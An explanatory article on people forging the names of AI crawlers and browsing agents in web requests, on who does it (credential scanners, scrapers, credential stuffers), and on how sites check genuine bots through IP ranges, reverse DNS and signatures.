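# Impersonation of AI crawlers and agents, and how websites verify genuine ones

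## How a website learns who is visiting

Impersonating an AI crawler or agent means sending web requests under the name of a bot that somebody else runs, usually a well-known one such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. This takes almost no skill, because a request for a web page names the program making it in a line of text that the program's author chooses and the protocol doesn't check. Forged names are common as a result. They matter because site owners use the name to decide which bots may read their pages and whom to blame when something goes wrong.

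Site owners do have ways to test a claimed name. All of them depend on what reaches the site along with the request.

### One request, taken apart

To get a page, a browser or bot (the "client") connects to the site's server and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request contains a verb for the action (GET to read, POST to submit), the path of the page, and headers, which are lines with a name and a value. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison set up a page that logged every header, then had ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operated a browser for its users, visit it. He published the logged headers in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025).

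One of the headers was the user agent string, which the client uses to identify itself. It was the string of Chrome 138 on a Mac and did not mention OpenAI. A client can put anything in this header. The network company Cloudflare warns in its developer documentation that "any HTTP client can send any User-Agent string". *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's definition of HTTP, says servers use the string to trace compatibility problems, work around the limits of particular browsers, and collect analytics, but does not list proof of identity as a use. The standard discourages clients from using another program's name, but if one does, the server may assume that the user wants the pages meant for that other program. This is reasonable for browsers, which have long copied each other's names to get the better version of a page, but it does not help a server detect an impostor.

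The log also held the network address from which the request came, which is much harder for a client to fake. A web connection begins with messages in both directions, so a client that gave a false return address would never receive the server's replies and could not finish connecting. It can, however, route the request through someone else's machine, and the site then records that machine's address. Such relaying can be harmless. Willison's site is behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the web, so his server learned the visitor's address from a header that Cloudflare had added. Clients can write such headers too, so a site should trust one only when it comes from an intermediary it knows.

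Other traits come from the software, and its user seldom thinks to set them. Before any HTTP passes over a secure connection, the client sends an opening message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and their order depend on the program and its encryption library. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that the message is therefore often characteristic of particular software, whatever name the client later gives. In a simpler example from Willison's log, the user agent string was for a Mac, but another header, which the browser normally fills in itself, gave the platform as Linux. A client can fake traits like these, but it takes more work than editing the user agent string.

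The request also carried a cryptographic signature and a header pointing to ChatGPT's domain. The signature is much better evidence of origin than a name in the user agent string would have been. Willison found it after first thinking that the agent was hiding its identity.

### Address ranges, DNS and signatures

An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind, is a 32-bit number that people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. Organisations hold addresses in blocks, and the number after a slash shows the size of the block. In 192.0.2.0/24, the first 24 bits are fixed and the other 8 vary, so the block contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses, from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A block ending in /n contains 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so a smaller number after the slash means a bigger block. A /16, for example, has 65,536 addresses. The newer IPv6 addresses have 128 bits and use the same slash notation. OpenAI publishes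 a separate list of addresses for each of its crawlers and fetchers, so a site can check whether a visitor's address is on the list for the bot it claims to be.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into the addresses that computers connect to, and the holder of a domain controls the records for its names. A separate set of records maps addresses back to host names, and whoever controls an address controls its record. When a request arrived at Willison's test page under the name of the crawler of Yandex, a Russian search engine, he looked up its address, got back a host name in Yandex's domain, and took this as confirmation. But the controller of an address can give it any host name, so a full check also requires looking up that host name and confirming that it leads back to the same address.

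A public-key signature depends on a secret, not on the sender's place in the network. The signer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To produce a signature, the signer runs an algorithm on the message and the private key. Anyone can then run a second algorithm on the message, the signature and the public key to check that a holder of the private key signed the message and that not a single character has changed since. The ticket seller SeatGeek, in an account of how it handles ChatGPT's agent, calls these two benefits proof of origin and integrity. Both hold only as long as the private key stays private and nobody can compute it from the public one. The site also needs some reason to think that the public key belongs to the company in question. In Willison's case the key was at a fixed location on ChatGPT's domain, where only OpenAI could have put it.

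### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

Each large AI company runs several bots, with different names for different activities. A crawler collects pages in bulk to train a model or build a search index; GPTBot, for example, collects them for training. A fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, retrieves a page when an assistant needs it to answer a user's question. A browsing agent operates a browser for a user, clicking, filling in forms, signing in and buying things. Google-Agent is Google's name for agents that run on its machines and navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request. Google's *Changelog* records the addition of the name on March 20, 2026.

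OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work in nearly the same way:

| Kind of bot | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler, for training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Crawler, for search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetcher | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |
| Browsing agent | ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Claude-Agent |

An operator decides when its crawler runs, while users trigger fetchers and browsing agents. This difference can show in the timing of requests. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, plotted requests by hour and region at Akamai, another company that carries and protects web traffic. Traffic from the ChatGPT and Perplexity fetchers fell during each region's night, but traffic from the crawlers did not. Claude-User, also a fetcher, showed no daily rhythm, which Lester accepts as evidence against a simple rule.

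A misbehaving crawler can copy pages and overload a server, but a misbehaving browsing agent can do more serious harm, such as spending someone's money, because of what it can access. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists stored passwords, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts among the things such an agent can access in a browser.

### robots.txt

Site owners state their wishes to bots in a file named robots.txt. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and the IETF published it as a formal standard in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, define the file as a series of groups, each of which opens with one or more crawler names and continues with rules about paths. A short one might read:

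```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

With these rules, the website asks GPTBot to stay away from the whole site and every other crawler to stay out of one folder. The crawler has to apply the rules itself. It downloads the file, looks for a group with its own name, uses the asterisk group if there is none, and follows the longest rule that matches the path it plans to request. The server only provides the file, and it would also serve the forbidden pages if a crawler requested them. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

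An impostor has no reason to read a site's robots.txt file. If a site bans GPTBot there and still logs many requests from "GPTBot", the crawler may be ignoring the ban or someone else may be using its name. The user agent string is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Robots.txt rules do not bind every genuine bot. OpenAI says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on December 9, 2025, the company removed wording that had put ChatGPT-User under robots.txt along with its crawlers. Anthropic, however, says that site owners can use the file to block Claude-User.

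On October 30, 2026, the big companies announced a way to address all their crawlers together. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, a site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, where the crawler's name would go. Microsoft will honor the signal from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal and will extend support over time. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that existing rules for each of its crawlers will continue to apply, and Anthropic will follow a rule that names ClaudeBot over the general signal. Compliance with the signal is voluntary, as it is for the rest of robots.txt.

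### What a name is worth

Owners who want to do more than ask can configure their servers to admit, slow down, charge or refuse a bot based on its name. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, 41.3% of the sites disallowed CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl, in their robots.txt files. ByteDance's Bytespider followed at 38.5% and GPTBot at about 38%. Sites also treat bots from the same company differently. According to Akamai's *How OpenAI Became the Majority Player*, its customers block or slow OpenAI's ChatGPT-User far more than they do OpenAI's GPTBot.

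Giving the right name can also get a visitor admitted. A site that opts out of OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, so businesses have a strong reason to let that bot through. OpenAI's guidance for advertisers says that firewalls often mistake its crawlers for hostile traffic and asks site owners to exempt them, "ideally based on our crawler user agents". A firewall that exempts visitors by user agent alone will admit anyone who uses a crawler's name. It would be safer to base the exemption on OpenAI's lists of IP addresses.

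Until recently, an impostor could do only limited damage with a trusted bot's name. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) explains that bot defences traditionally limited "good" bots to GET requests, so they could only read pages. A browsing agent that books a hotel room has to submit a form, which takes a POST request, and a site that wants the agent's business must allow that. If the site grants permission based on a name alone, an impostor gets it too, and can try stolen passwords on the login page or place fraudulent orders. Radware sells bot protection and has an interest in raising alarm, but the argument doesn't depend on its data, because it follows from the tasks browsing agents are meant to do.

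### Neighbouring problems

An impostor is a client that uses the name of someone else's crawler or agent. AI agents can also pass as an ordinary person's browser. Fayolle and colleagues describe agents that run a complete browser, imitate human patterns of interaction, and sometimes work from the user's own computer. These agents don't declare themselves, but they don't forge anyone's name either. A website therefore can't tell from the user agent string alone whether a request came from the AI company it names, or whether a plain Chrome string belongs to a person. In Willison's log, for example, ChatGPT agent had a plain Chrome string, and only the request's signature identified it.

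Criminals also copy AI brands to spread malware, for example with a fake ChatGPT app. This fraud targets people who trust the brand. It doesn't involve a website trying to identify a visitor, so the tests websites use to check requests don't apply.

### Identity, permission and conduct

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization is the site's decision about what that sender may do. A newspaper can refuse a request that it knows comes from the real GPTBot, and it can serve its front page to a visitor it knows nothing about.

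Proving a crawler's identity does not guarantee that it will behave well. Fayolle and colleagues note that training crawlers, including GPTBot, sometimes revisit changing pages several times a day and can accidentally bring a site down. Cloudflare's procedures treat identity and conduct separately. *The age of agents* introduces a list of "signed agents", which the company recognises by their signatures, alongside its older list of "verified bots". A service can join the older list only if it follows Cloudflare's policy. A browsing agent's conduct may also depend on its user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it, so a signature from OpenAI does not show which user made the request.

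Even a correct identification can lead to a wrong accusation, as Willison found on the day of his test. Just over a minute after ChatGPT agent visited his unpublished page, Microsoft's Bingbot requested it too, and the Yandex crawler requested a second test page. He checked Bingbot's address with Microsoft's own tool and the Yandex address in DNS, and concluded that both crawlers were genuine. He then announced that ChatGPT agent seemed to be leaking the addresses of pages to search engines. A reader asked whether he had switched on a Cloudflare feature that alerts search engines when pages change. He had switched it on some time earlier and forgotten about it. Willison deleted the posts and corrected the article.

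## Who forges AI bot names, and what for

Nobody keeps a register of forged bot names, so the evidence comes from a few companies that watch web traffic, one administrator's server log and two academic studies. In the best documented cases, the impostors were looking for passwords and keys, and the people behind them remain anonymous.

### Hunting for credentials

Many web applications keep secrets such as database passwords, cloud account keys and tokens for other services in a file called .env. A badly configured server sends this file to anybody who requests the path /.env, so scanners try that path on one site after another.

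GreyNoise, a security company with sensors across the internet, reported on August 28, 2026 that a group of scanners had been doing this under the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. Requests using six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came in almost equal volume from the same 824 addresses between July 28 and August 23. These requests also had the same client fingerprint, so the same software probably made them all. Besides .env files, the scanners looked for cloud access keys, private keys and password stores. According to PPC Land, some of the activity targeted a known flaw in Vite, a tool for building websites, that lets outsiders read files they shouldn't.

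The names were almost certainly false. GreyNoise compared the scanners' addresses with the lists that the four companies publish and found no matches. In the same weeks, it also recorded thousands of visits by the real ClaudeBot from Anthropic's published addresses. The real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other path (12% of its traffic) and never requested a credential file. The scanners never requested robots.txt under the six forged names. Their user agent string for ClaudeBot was identical to Anthropic's.

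The scanners' other names were less accurate. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions from "Google-Extended", a term that publishers write in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. No Google program sends that name, and the scanners' author had probably copied it from a robots.txt file. Radware's advice on telling real agents from false ones also mistakenly lists Google-Extended as an agent, and suggests verifying it by DNS lookup. The scanners used two Amazon names even more often, and neither matched the one that Amazon documents.

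The 824 addresses were in 795 different /24 blocks. A site that refused all of those blocks would shut out 203,520 addresses (795 × 256), most of them presumably legitimate.

The scanners' author may not have cared much about AI names in particular, which look like a few entries in a long rotation. Over 90 days, the same fingerprint appeared with more than 1,500 user agent strings, most of them for ordinary browsers.

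GreyNoise sees only the incoming requests, so it cannot tell whether any organisation returned a file, and it does not identify who was responsible. PPC Land points out that GreyNoise also never lists the eight companies. DeepSeek, for example, is in the headline but is not among the four companies behind the six matched names.

Other firms have seen similar scanning. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay*, from October 2026, counts over 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for .env files, credentials and the metadata of Git, which programmers use to store code. Fastly delivers working websites to their visitors, so this scanning probably reached real sites as well as a security company's sensors. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation*, from the same autumn, describes a single actor who posed as 32 AI bots to hunt for credentials across 48% of affected organisations. That figure covers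 only organisations already affected, not websites in general. One scanner can easily hit all three companies' systems, so their counts may overlap.

The technique is easiest to see in a single server log. On May 16, 2026, one address sent thirteen requests in one second to the site axilog.io. Murray (2026), in *One IP, Six Crawler Identities, One Second*, published the log lines. The visitor used six names:

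| Name used | Paths requested |
|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | the home page; /api/env (twice) |
| GPTBot | /sitemap.xml; /sitemap-index.xml |
| PerplexityBot | /actuator/env (twice) |
| YandexBot | /robots.txt; /config.json; /appsettings.json |
| Baiduspider | /api/config (twice) |
| bingbot | /secrets.json |

The visitor probed paths such as /secrets.json and /actuator/env, where carelessly configured applications expose their settings. The probes found nothing, and the visitor got only the home page, robots.txt and the site's list of pages. Murray, who founded the software company SpeyTech, argues that no published crawler uses several identities from one address, so the combination reveals an impostor. The argument is hard to dispute when the names belong to rival companies.

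The log gives little support to Murray's other view, that the harmless requests were meant to find out how the server treats each bot before the real probes began. All thirteen requests fall in the same second, and the visitor never requested the same page under two names, which it would have had to do to compare the responses. A program that drew a name from a list for each path would leave much the same log.

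Murray's detection software reports only five false names for this visitor because it doesn't flag a name unless requests under it go to sensitive paths. The two requests made as "GPTBot" were just for the list of pages, so the software attributes them to the real GPTBot, though they were surely as false as the rest. This impostor also fetched robots.txt, which GreyNoise's scanners never did under their six names. A site therefore can't treat a request for that file as a sign of a genuine crawler.

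### Trying stolen passwords and submitting forms

In credential stuffing, criminals take usernames and passwords stolen from one site and try them in bulk on others, because people reuse passwords. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes a case that Cequence found. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and resulted in errors.

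That was about one and a half times the visits from all genuine agents that week in the five industries where the firm counted them. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because one attacker with a list of stolen passwords can produce any number of visits, while genuine agents visit when a user gives them a task. There is also no sign that the attacker got into an account.

Genuine agents sometimes sign in, which makes such an attack slightly harder to spot. Pogorelec reports that in a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% were to read pages or compare products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI requests to login pages rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026 on sites protected by DataDome, a seller of bot defences.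 *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar shift at Akamai, where AI crawler traffic has moved to POST requests, the kind that submit forms. Online shops received 44.8% of these requests. Akamai did not say what the requests did, so the figure could include abuse as well as shopping.

In November 2025, Radware warned that impostors could submit forms under agents' names. It had "high confidence" that criminals were already building and using such bots, but gave no traffic counts. The marketplace case is the closest to a confirmation so far, but it is incomplete because every sign-in failed and Pogorelec does not report that the false name got the attacker any permission.

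Radware also advised sites to watch above all for false Claude and Grok bots, because neither Anthropic nor xAI, Grok's developer, published IP addresses to check them against, though Anthropic now does. Forgers don't seem to have cared much whether a name could be checked. The scanners GreyNoise observed used the names of four companies in almost equal volume, and all four publish their addresses. An attacker who expects most sites not to check has no reason to prefer a name that is hard to check.

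### Scraping

Other impostors scrape websites, meaning that they copy pages automatically and in volume. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers traffic sent to the company's customers under the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers from July 16 to 29, 2025. The company, which sells bot protection, found that the false bots mainly scraped. They most often targeted education, news and photo-sharing sites, but also targeted property, travel and shopping sites.

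Some of the targets were unusually specific. Impostors requested one luxury property listing more than 54,000 times on a single site and 88,900 times across 19 platforms. Three earnings reports from one corporation drew between 31,000 and 43,000 requests each, and an article about oversized avocados drew more than 15,000.

HUMAN Security suggests that rival estate agents may have been watching the market. This would fit the wider pattern in the same city, where impostors sent more than 343,000 requests for over 25,000 listings, or about one per listing per day. But the luxury listing received 54,000 requests in two weeks, or one every 22 seconds, and nobody needs to check the price of a house that often. A badly written program stuck in a loop would explain those requests at least as well.

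One HUMAN Security customer's blog about AI received over 7,000 requests a day, mainly under the names of the Perplexity, Mistral and ChatGPT fetchers. The requests came from more than 10,000 IP addresses in three address blocks, and 61% of the addresses sent only one or two requests. HUMAN Security suspects that the scraper ran as a serverless function, a small program that a hosting company runs briefly on its own machines. Such a scraper can change its address constantly, so limiting requests per address does little to slow it.

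### Estimates of the forged share

In the same two weeks of traffic, HUMAN Security classified 5.7% of the requests whose user agent string named one of the 16 bots as forged, because their network details didn't match the operators' documentation. The share was 16.4% for ChatGPT-User, 2.6% for MistralAI-User, 1.5% for GPTBot, 1.1% for Perplexity-User, and about 0.1% for DuckDuckGo's bots.

ChatGPT-User accounted for 1.99 million of the roughly 2 million forged requests a day, so the 5.7% figure almost entirely reflects that one name. The figure is open to doubt, because the genuine ChatGPT-User requests came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which many other companies also use, and so did all but about 0.2% of the supposedly forged ones. HUMAN Security believes the scrapers deliberately used addresses close to OpenAI's to fool sites that check the network but not the exact address.

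Its examples are 74.7.35.0, 74.7.36.0 and 40.84.221.0, the last of which is near two ranges on OpenAI's list (40.84.221.208/28 and 40.84.221.224/28). All three end in zero, and software that anonymises logs often replaces the last number of an address with a zero. If that happened here, a genuine request from 40.84.221.225 would appear as 40.84.221.0, which isn't on the list, and be counted as forged. Requests from machines that OpenAI started using before it updated its list would also be counted as forged.

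On the other hand, the number of requests counted as forged stayed flat while genuine requests varied between roughly 9 and 12 million a day. If these requests were mislabelled genuine ones, their number should have varied too, but the published figures aren't enough to rule out mislabelling.

DataDome's figures for early 2026 are much lower. Its *AI Traffic Report* gives PerplexityBot the highest share of forged requests of any agent, at nearly 2.4%, so ChatGPT-User's share must have been below that. HUMAN Security had found a share of 16.4% for ChatGPT-User seven months earlier. Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent, had the most forged requests, at 16.4 million, followed by ChatGPT-User with 7.9 million. Together, these forgeries equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests DataDome recorded in January and February, or perhaps twice that, since the company's chart of forgeries covers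 only February.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied logs of about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites from February and March 2025. The addresses were scrambled for privacy, so the researchers looked for impostors using the network each visitor came from. Most bots came overwhelmingly from one network. For example, 99.76% of GPTBot's traffic came from Microsoft's. The researchers therefore assumed that if one network accounts for over 90% of a bot's visits, visits under that name from any other network are probably forged.

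The rule flagged 18 bots, among them GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Meta-externalagent. Most of the flagged bots had, on average, fewer than five suspicious visits. The main exceptions were the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, with 381 suspicious visits out of 15,132 (2.5%), Googlebot, with 33 out of 9,103 (0.4%), and Skype's link previewer, with 26 out of 831 (3.1%).

Kim and colleagues say that they cannot prove forgery, and some of the flags look wrong. AhrefsBot, the crawler of the marketing-software company Ahrefs, was flagged because of visits from a network that bears Ahrefs's name. Microsoft's Bingbot was flagged partly because of visits from a second Microsoft network. The rule also misses any impostor who rents a machine in the cloud that the real bot uses. If HUMAN Security is right about ChatGPT-User, the rule would have caught about one forgery in 500. The university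 had also filtered out suspicious visitors using lists of known bot addresses, so many impostors may never have reached the logs.

Any such rate depends heavily on where it is measured. GreyNoise's sensors are well placed to record scanners that try every machine on the internet, but they cannot show how many impostors visit a newspaper. Rijo notes that about 60% of DataDome's customers sit behind a delivery network that has already removed some bots, which is why the company calls its figures for automated traffic "a conservative lower bound". DataDome's customers also pay for bot protection, perhaps because they attract more attacks than most. Cloudflare, which measures at the edge of its network, put bots of all kinds at 57.4% of web page traffic in one week around the start of June 2026, while DataDome put them at about 26.5% of requests over the year to June. Rijo attributes the gap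 largely to differences in method.

Most of the counts also come from companies that sell bot defences and benefit when customers are worried. Rijo adds that DataDome's attack figures include blocked attempts and that nobody has independently audited the figures.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*, reports on a survey of 300 leaders in US financial services by Fingerprint, which sells technology for identifying devices. Of the respondents, 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. That figure doesn't measure how much forged traffic they received, because a firm that had noticed one impostor could give the same answer as a firm that had noticed a million. Although 95% were confident that they could tell real assistants from false ones, only 45% reported detecting and stopping forged traffic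 in real time.

### What an AI name gets an impostor

The usual explanation is that forgers use AI bot names because websites trust them. DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) argues that security systems give well-known agent names "implicit trust". HUMAN Security guesses that scrapers like the names of fetchers because site owners let fetchers in for visibility, and because fetchers visit on demand, so irregular traffic under their names attracts little notice. Some sites probably do exempt AI bots by name, but popular sites are much more likely to refuse a client that calls itself an AI bot than one that calls itself a browser.

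Chen, Chen and Karray measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 sites drawn from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Their program requested each page under 15 names from the same address and with the same software, so that only the user agent string changed. It also requested the page three times as Chrome, and they counted a refusal only if the site had served all three Chrome requests. The table gives the percentage of sites that refused each name. The last two columns cover only the home pages of a smaller sample.

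| Name sent | University network | Home connection | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| python-requests (a common programming library) | 23.1 | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 21.0 | 16.4 |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8 | 22.7 | 13.9 |

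Chen and colleagues tried eight AI bot names from a university network and found refusal rates between 17.7% and 27.8%. An unknown bot name was refused far less often than any of them. When the same program called itself Chrome, 61% of the refusals disappeared. A scraper that requests only public pages, and does so slowly, would therefore do best to pose as a browser. On less popular sites, the fetchers' names were refused less often, at about 8 to 11%, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot were still refused about 20% of the time.

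Most sites let in almost any bot. In a DataDome test of 21,491 popular sites, which Rijo describes, 65.3% admitted all ten of the company's test bots. PPC Land reports that in a separate test, DataDome visited 698,214 sites under a false assistant name, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it. Because most sites are so open, this second result doesn't mean that the false name helped.

Websites admit genuine AI bots more readily than forged ones. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' own bot, which called itself "Claude-User". The real fetcher received 77% of the pages and declined another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%. The two bots differed in both address and software, so the test can't show which difference mattered. Many sites, or the companies that protect them, evidently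 check more than the name. An impostor that uses a famous name may face a check that it would have escaped under an obscure one.

Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused bots in general, with 32% refusing the unknown bot and 45% refusing ChatGPT-User. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the unknown bot while 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which Chen and colleagues read as the effect of a rule aimed at AI names.

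An AI name may still be useful in ways that this study could not detect. The researchers left out every site that refused their Chrome requests, so they could not find sites that block an automated "Chrome" but admit a known AI bot. They sent each site at most one request every two seconds, so they could not tell whether known bots are allowed to go faster, which would matter to a bulk scraper. They also did not test login pages or shopping carts, where Radware expects a false name to do the most harm. They did find a small advantage on 0.2 to 0.6% of sites, which answered requests under AI names with a finished page but sent browsers a nearly empty one to fill in by running scripts. The finished page is easier to scrape.

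## Checking the network address: reverse DNS and published ranges

An impostor can put any name in a request, but it can't easily fake the address it connects from. When a client asks to connect, the server sends a hard-to-predict 32-bit number to the address the client gave, and the client has to send back that number plus one. An impostor that gave someone else's address would not receive the number and would have to guess it, with odds of about one in 4.3 billion. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, opens connections differently, but the client still has to use what the server sent back.

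Radware warned in November 2025 that an attacker can pass as a good AI bot with just ChatGPT's user agent string and either residential proxies or "IP spoofing techniques". A site that checks addresses would stop both methods. A residential proxy relays the request through somebody's home connection, so the site sees an IP address that no AI company claims. To pass the check, the attacker would have to take over one of the AI operator's machines or divert internet routing for the operator's addresses, which takes much more work than editing a header.

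In an interview published on October 28, 2026, Gary Illyes, who works on Google Search and spent years on its crawler team, said he could set up a script that looks like Googlebot in "probably 30 seconds" because the user agent string is so easy to copy. The host name attached to the visitor's address is a second layer of evidence. He called the address itself "the most valuable right now" because Google, Apple, Bing and OpenAI all publish the addresses their crawlers use (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Illyes also took part in early work on signing requests, so he may well have meant that this could change.

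A site can connect an IP address to a company through host names in DNS or the company's published list of address ranges.

### Two lookups in opposite directions

Google introduced the DNS check in 2007, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021). Google's current procedure has four steps:

1. Look up the host name for the address in the log (the reverse lookup).
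2. Check that the host name is in googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com.
3. Look up the address for that host name (the forward lookup).
4. Check that this is the address from the log.

Checking an address with a reverse lookup and then a forward lookup is usually called forward-confirmed reverse DNS. Google demonstrates both lookups with the standard `host` command. In its first example, the reverse lookup for 66.249.66.1 returns crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com, and the forward lookup for that name returns the original address, so the visitor passes.

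DNS stores the host name for 66.249.66.1 in a record called 1.66.249.66.in-addr.arpa. The four numbers are reversed because domain names put the most general part last (.com), while addresses put it first. This order lets whoever holds the block 66.249.66.0/24 control every name ending in 66.249.66.in-addr.arpa and write any host name in those records.

The forward lookup is necessary because an impostor who controls 192.0.2.7 can give it the host name crawl-192-0-2-7.googlebot.com without Google's permission. But Google controls the records of googlebot.com, so a forward lookup of that name returns either nothing or a different address. To pass, the impostor would also need control of Google's domain.

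In symbols, let R(*a*) be the host names that a reverse lookup returns for address *a*, and F(*h*) the addresses that a forward lookup returns for host name *h*. The address passes if R(*a*) contains a name *h* in one of the operator's domains and F(*h*) contains *a*. Here is how four visitors calling themselves Googlebot would fare:

| Visitor | Host name from the reverse lookup | In googlebot.com? | Leads back to the address? |
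|---|---|---|---|
| The real Googlebot | crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com | Yes | Yes |
| A careless impostor | 195-154-194-111.rev.poneytelecom.eu | No | Irrelevant |
| An impostor who copies Google's host names | crawl-192-0-2-7.googlebot.com | Yes | No |
| An impostor with a look-alike domain | googlebot.com.impostor.example | No | Yes |

Some impostors are careless enough to be exposed by a reverse lookup alone. Perishable Press' *Example of a Spoofed Search Engine Bot* reproduces two log entries from February 2016 in which clients claiming to be Googlebot requested paths typical of someone looking for a way into a site. Their host names belonged to a Chinese broadband network and a hosting company, not to Google.

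The same article locates the two addresses in China and France. Location is a poor test for Google's crawlers. In August 2026, Illyes explained that the declared location of an address you manage is "just a text bit you can set", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot Say They Are Coming From California But Might Not* (2026). The declared location of Googlebot's addresses is mostly Mountain View, California, but the traffic leaves Google's network in many places.

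### How the DNS check goes wrong

In step 2, the host name has to end in ".googlebot.com", including the leading dot. Searching for "googlebot.com" anywhere in the name would accept googlebot.com.impostor.example, and checking the ending without the dot would accept notgooglebot.com. The forward lookup doesn't catch either mistake, because an impostor who owns the domain can make the host name resolve to the address being checked. The pattern should also allow more levels before the ending, as in another of Google's examples, geo-crawl-35-247-243-240.geo.googlebot.com.

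Another problem arises when a cloud company shares a domain with its customers. Google's step 2 accepts googleusercontent.com, which includes host names for App Engine, a service that runs customers' programs. Google gives the example of a website that fetches news feeds at its users' request. TrustMyIP, an address lookup site, points out that anyone can deploy a program there. Such a program could call itself Googlebot and pass all four steps. Google's documentation has a table of the host name patterns for each type of crawler and fetcher. Googlebot's host names are all in googlebot.com, so a site checking Googlebot should accept only that domain.

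DNS lookups also take time. Whoever controls the visitor's address chooses the server that answers the reverse lookup, and that server may be slow or may not answer. A site that waits for both lookups before it serves a page delays genuine crawlers and ties up its own machines. Sites can limit the number of lookups by checking only visitors that use a known bot's name and storing the result for each address. Google recommends the command-line method for one-off checks and its published lists for large-scale checks.

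Cloudflare does the lookups in advance, according to its *IP validation* documentation. The company collects the addresses from which it has seen a bot's user agent string, looks up their host names, and stores the addresses whose host names are in the bot owner's domain. This description includes no forward lookup. The documentation may just omit that step, but if Cloudflare skips it, anyone who controls the reverse DNS for an address could get that address onto the approved list.

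Microsoft's checks for Bingbot have given conflicting results. A genuine Bingbot address should have a host name in search.msn.com. Microsoft also publishes a list of address ranges and runs a web page where anyone can test an address. Wright reports in *Verify Bingbot IP Addresses Against Reverse DNS and Microsoft's Published List* that site owners had visits from the block 40.77.202.0/24, but the reverse lookup returned no usable host name, even though the block is on Microsoft's list and the web page accepted it. A site relying on DNS alone would have turned away what Microsoft considers its own crawler. That is a serious mistake, because Bing's index also feeds Microsoft Copilot, Yahoo Search and part of DuckDuckGo.

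Wright, who works on bot verification for TrustMyIP, treats a confirmed host name as conclusive and a failed lookup as weak evidence. This is right about lookups that time out or return nothing, and in those cases a site should check the published list before it refuses the visitor. A lookup that returns an unrelated company's host name is much stronger evidence. For example, if a visitor claims to be Googlebot but its host name belongs to a Chinese broadband company, the claim is false.

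### Testing an address against a list

In 2012, search engines did not publish their addresses. Bing (2012) told site owners that its addresses "can change any time", and that a server with a fixed list might block new crawling machines by mistake. Google published a list in November 2021, and Microsoft did the same within days (Search Engine Roundtable, *BingBot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Microsoft Bing*, 2021). Programs can download both lists repeatedly, which largely resolves Bing's earlier objection as long as the operator updates the file and the site keeps downloading it.

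To check a visitor, the site reads the bot's name in the user agent string, finds the operator's list of address blocks for that bot, and tests whether the visitor's address is in any of them. Most visitors are on no operator's list, which is not suspicious in itself. Centinel Analytica's *Is that request really Googlebot?* advises sites to act only when a visitor uses an operator's name from an address that the operator's evidence doesn't cover. On the median site in Centinel Analytica's data, one in seven requests using Googlebot's name did not come from Google.

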